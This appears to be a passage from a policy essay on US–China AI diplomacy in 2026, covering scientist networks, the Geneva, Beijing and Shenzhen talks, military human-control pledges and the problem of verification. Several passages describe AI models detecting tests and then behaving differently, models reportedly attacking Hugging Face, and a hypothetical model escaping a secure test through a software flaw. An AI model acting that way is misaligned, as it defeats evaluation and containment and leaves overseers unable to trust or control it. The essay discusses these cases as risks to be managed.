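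The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, has closer links to governments. Leaders at the Bletchley Park summit asked for it, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps to run its secretariat. More than 100 experts advised on the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, though it may be incomplete.

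In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting on research priorities for AI safety. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the results in July as the Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They also included people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and two researchers from a Chinese state academy. No contributor is listed as working for a US government agency.

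Americans and Chinese who do not represent their governments also meet in what diplomats call Track 2 talks. Asia Society considers Beijing-based Concordia AI the most active link between the two countries' safety researchers. Concordia staff helped write the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. Participants usually keep Track 2 talks private, so outsiders can rarely tell what the talks achieved.

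These networks share many leading members. Yao and Zhang signed the red lines, advise the *International AI Safety Report* and sit on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee, and Bengio has a leading role in all three projects. People who meet this often probably trust one another, and Cross thought that such cohesion makes experts more persuasive. But the overlap also means that when the three projects give governments the same advice, their agreement partly reflects the views of the same people.

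The networks also lack part of what Haas thought an epistemic community needs. The researchers who proposed red lines shared a policy aim but had no official standing. The *International AI Safety Report* is official, but it takes no position on policy, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree to nominate experts. The Singapore Consensus also describes itself as "not a policy document". Governments have therefore supported these scientists most when they describe the problem without recommending what to do about it.

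The Chinese members have closer formal ties to their government than the American members have to theirs. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, sits on the Singapore steering committee, as does Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Americans on it include university professors and the head of an industry association. The Chinese members may therefore find it easier to reach their own officials, but their posts give American officials a reason to suspect that they are repeating Beijing's position.

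### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2023 the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

Accounts differ on whom the two countries sent to the Geneva talks. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society says that both sides relied on generalists. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China appears to have treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States appears to have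 wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, Washington could learn little from China's willingness to attend about how dangerous Chinese leaders thought AI was.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. By mid-2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society. As far as outsiders know, neither government had wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so neither gave anything up.

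The Geneva talks lapsed when Trump took office. He and Xi agreed to start new ones at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced the agreement as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who expected the first session to settle only basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. That session took place shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, where he and Trump agreed on an ongoing dialogue and a channel for incidents.

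On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that their interests would not always coincide. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither who would staff the channel nor how an alert would be handled was public.

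Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account contained little new beyond a promise to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), and the American side had not yet published one. The next day Bessent announced on television that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

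Neither government put this agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. They could have, because the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that same day. The declaration says a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and none of its four points concerns AI.

The scope of the military pledge is unclear without a text. Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview, as quoted in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence") and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the attack would break the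 first rule but not the second. HuffPost Greece reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi had agreed on the value of at least minimal guardrails but had not defined "minimal".

The table sets out what each agreement would ask of a state that still wanted to win the race.

| Agreement | What the public knows | Why a state determined to win could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions, November 2024 | The principle, from official accounts of the Lima meeting | It does not want a machine to start a nuclear war |
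| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | That both exist or soon will, but not how the channel works | It wants to avoid a war by mistake |
| Exchange of testing methods, expected in November 2026 | Bessent's description | Better tests make its own AI more reliable |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's description | A loose definition would permit most weapons it wants |
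| Limits on developing more capable AI | No such agreement exists | It would have to accept a slower pace, and would do so only if it expected to gain from the rival's restraint |

Trump has said outright that the United States will not slow down. In September he opposed sharing technology with China, telling reporters "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. On 20 November he spoke of joint safeguards but added, "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Chinese government has been less direct. Its Foreign Ministry did not endorse Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. In Shenzhen Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, which a country can attempt without slowing development.

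Agreements that states can reach without changing their interests might still change those interests later. If American and Chinese officials regularly compared evidence about systems that resist control, each might come to believe the other was worried. But a hotline could also make racing more attractive. In the illustrative game, a frightened government had reason to hold back alone only if a second racer added enough danger. An effective hotline would reduce that added danger, so the government might decide it could race safely.

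### Did the scientists reach the negotiators?

The Chinese scientists' advice could plausibly have reached the talks. The Foreign Ministry relies on Xue's institute at Tsinghua University, so a diplomat preparing for the dialogue could have learned about the Singapore Consensus from someone who helped produce it. But the Foreign Ministry did not run the new talks alone. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees trade negotiations with the United States, worked with Bessent to set up the dialogue.

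The American route looks weaker. Asia Society reports that US officials, including those at the government's testing body, CAISI, had not seriously engaged with China's safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended. As far as the public record shows, Bessent knew about dangerous AI mainly through the Mythos episode, on which Anthropic had briefed the government.

Some of the scientists' ideas did appear in Bessent's speech. The Singapore Consensus called for better tests before models are released, shared reporting of serious cyber incidents and reliable human oversight, and Bessent mentioned something close to each. However, Biden's officials, AI companies and Britain's institute had all promoted tests and oversight too, so the resemblance does not show where he got his ideas. Evidence of influence would be stronger if an official agreement repeated unusual wording or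 a technical threshold from an earlier scientists' statement, or if a delegation included network members. Asia Society planned to watch whether China included the safety researcher Zeng Yi, but the accounts of the talks by Mint and the Washington Examiner name only senior officials.

Incidents explain the timing of the talks better than the networks do. The International Dialogues had been meeting since 2023, but their members' warnings did not stop the official talks from lapsing in 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials began quietly discussing an emergency channel before the May summit because Mythos had alarmed both governments. It also quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue Biden's dialogue and found it uninterested. He said that had "all changed in the past few weeks". American officials may have misjudged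 what alarmed Beijing, but they were well placed to know why their own government had become interested.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, after the presidents had agreed to talk, so the attack cannot have started the process, though it may have made an incident channel seem more urgent. Before the September session, Scott Singer, a China specialist who worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, told ThePrint that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

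Trade diplomacy explains who ran the talks. Bessent already led the trade negotiations, and Asia Society says the AI dialogue grew out of them. Presidents who meet several times in a year also need results to announce, and a dialogue requires little of either side. But trade does not explain why the two sides chose AI. George Chen, a consultant who attended the business summit in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI, so negotiators looking only for a quick success could have focused on farm trade instead.

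The leaders' rapport helped keep the talks going. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and Trump told him they would never have a problem while they were both in charge. But their rapport did not produce limits. Trump had been equally warm in September, when he refused to slow down, and in November his administration tightened chip controls three days before the meeting.

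The scientists most likely influenced what the two governments could discuss once an incident had made them willing to talk. Haas would count that as influence, but it falls well short of persuading two rivals to want advanced AI less. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. That would be simple learning by the United States, because its goal of leading would stay the same.

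### What rivals can safely share

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues argue that countries and companies can share much of their research on AI's risks "at little to no competitive cost", except where it touches sensitive intellectual property. The argument works best when both rivals fear the same third party, such as terrorists who might use AI to make a pathogen. The Consensus proposes worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make such an attack harder without helping either rival build a better model.

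Research on control is also promising. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, so they may behave well in the test and differently afterwards. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at a Brookings discussion that American and Chinese researchers could work on this problem and on measuring the risk of losing control. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding limits on either side. But they would also strengthen each country's rival somewhat, because a country can do more with an AI system it can reliably control, including in war.

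Hacking is much harder to discuss, although it led the two governments to start talks. A good test of a model's hacking ability may show which weaknesses the tester knows about and which attacks the tester considers possible. In June Trump ordered his agencies to keep their own tests of this kind secret. Asia Society expects cybersecurity to be one of the dialogue's early topics, but warns that Chinese operations against American infrastructure have made the topic especially sensitive. It thinks nuclear and biological misuse may be easier places to start.

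American officials have already found one way to share an AI safeguard without revealing nuclear secrets. Since April 2024, US nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The company and the government then developed a filter that detects dangerous requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers. The United States could in principle offer China a similar method while keeping the weapons knowledge to itself, but Chinese experts would have to trust a filter they could not fully check.

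Incident reports create a further problem, because evidence that a model is dangerous is often also evidence that it is capable. Suppose an American laboratory tells Beijing that its model escaped from a secure test by finding an unknown software flaw. China learns that loss of control is a real danger, and also that the Americans have a model that can find such flaws. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, learning that a rival is close can make both sides take more risks. Kyle Chan of Brookings therefore proposed "selective sharing", which would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and expand gradually. This would be safer, but each government would learn less about what the other knew.

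Researchers in China also argue that they cannot properly assess a model without access to it. Officials in Washington can easily read this as a request for American technology. The same difficulty would arise if American testers asked to examine unreleased Chinese models.

### Verification and missing institutions

A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is almost impossible to check from outside. Satellite photographs of a missile launcher cannot show whether an officer or a machine chose the target. Even honest compliance might mean little, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is still involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

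Limits on development would be easier to check if they covered chips and large data centres, but the two governments have not begun to negotiate any. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not yet a suitable framework because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that negotiations need. He preferred to start with standards and guidelines. These could help produce the missing data, but a state could follow them without slowing development.

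Both governments also lack an institution that could carry out a technical agreement. CAISI can test models but cannot stop their release. The White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small staff, and the Treasury has little experience with AI.

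China's testing expertise is spread across several institutes, so CAISI has no obvious counterpart. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make cooperation awkward. The agencies with real power over Chinese AI, including the security services and the armed forces, may not attend the talks.

Asia Society concludes that without better institutions, an endorsement from the two presidents "produces a channel rather than a process". The Geneva talks support this, since they had presidential backing but did not continue under the next president. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build enough capacity to make presidents less necessary. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish a text, name the people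 who will run the incident channel or allow the testing bodies to work together.

Weak institutions may reflect how little the two governments want an agreement. Britain turned a small taskforce into one of the world's leading AI testing bodies in less than a year once its prime minister wanted one. The United States and China have far more money and more AI researchers, so either could quickly build a capable body of its own if its leaders thought controlling AI mattered as much as developing it first.
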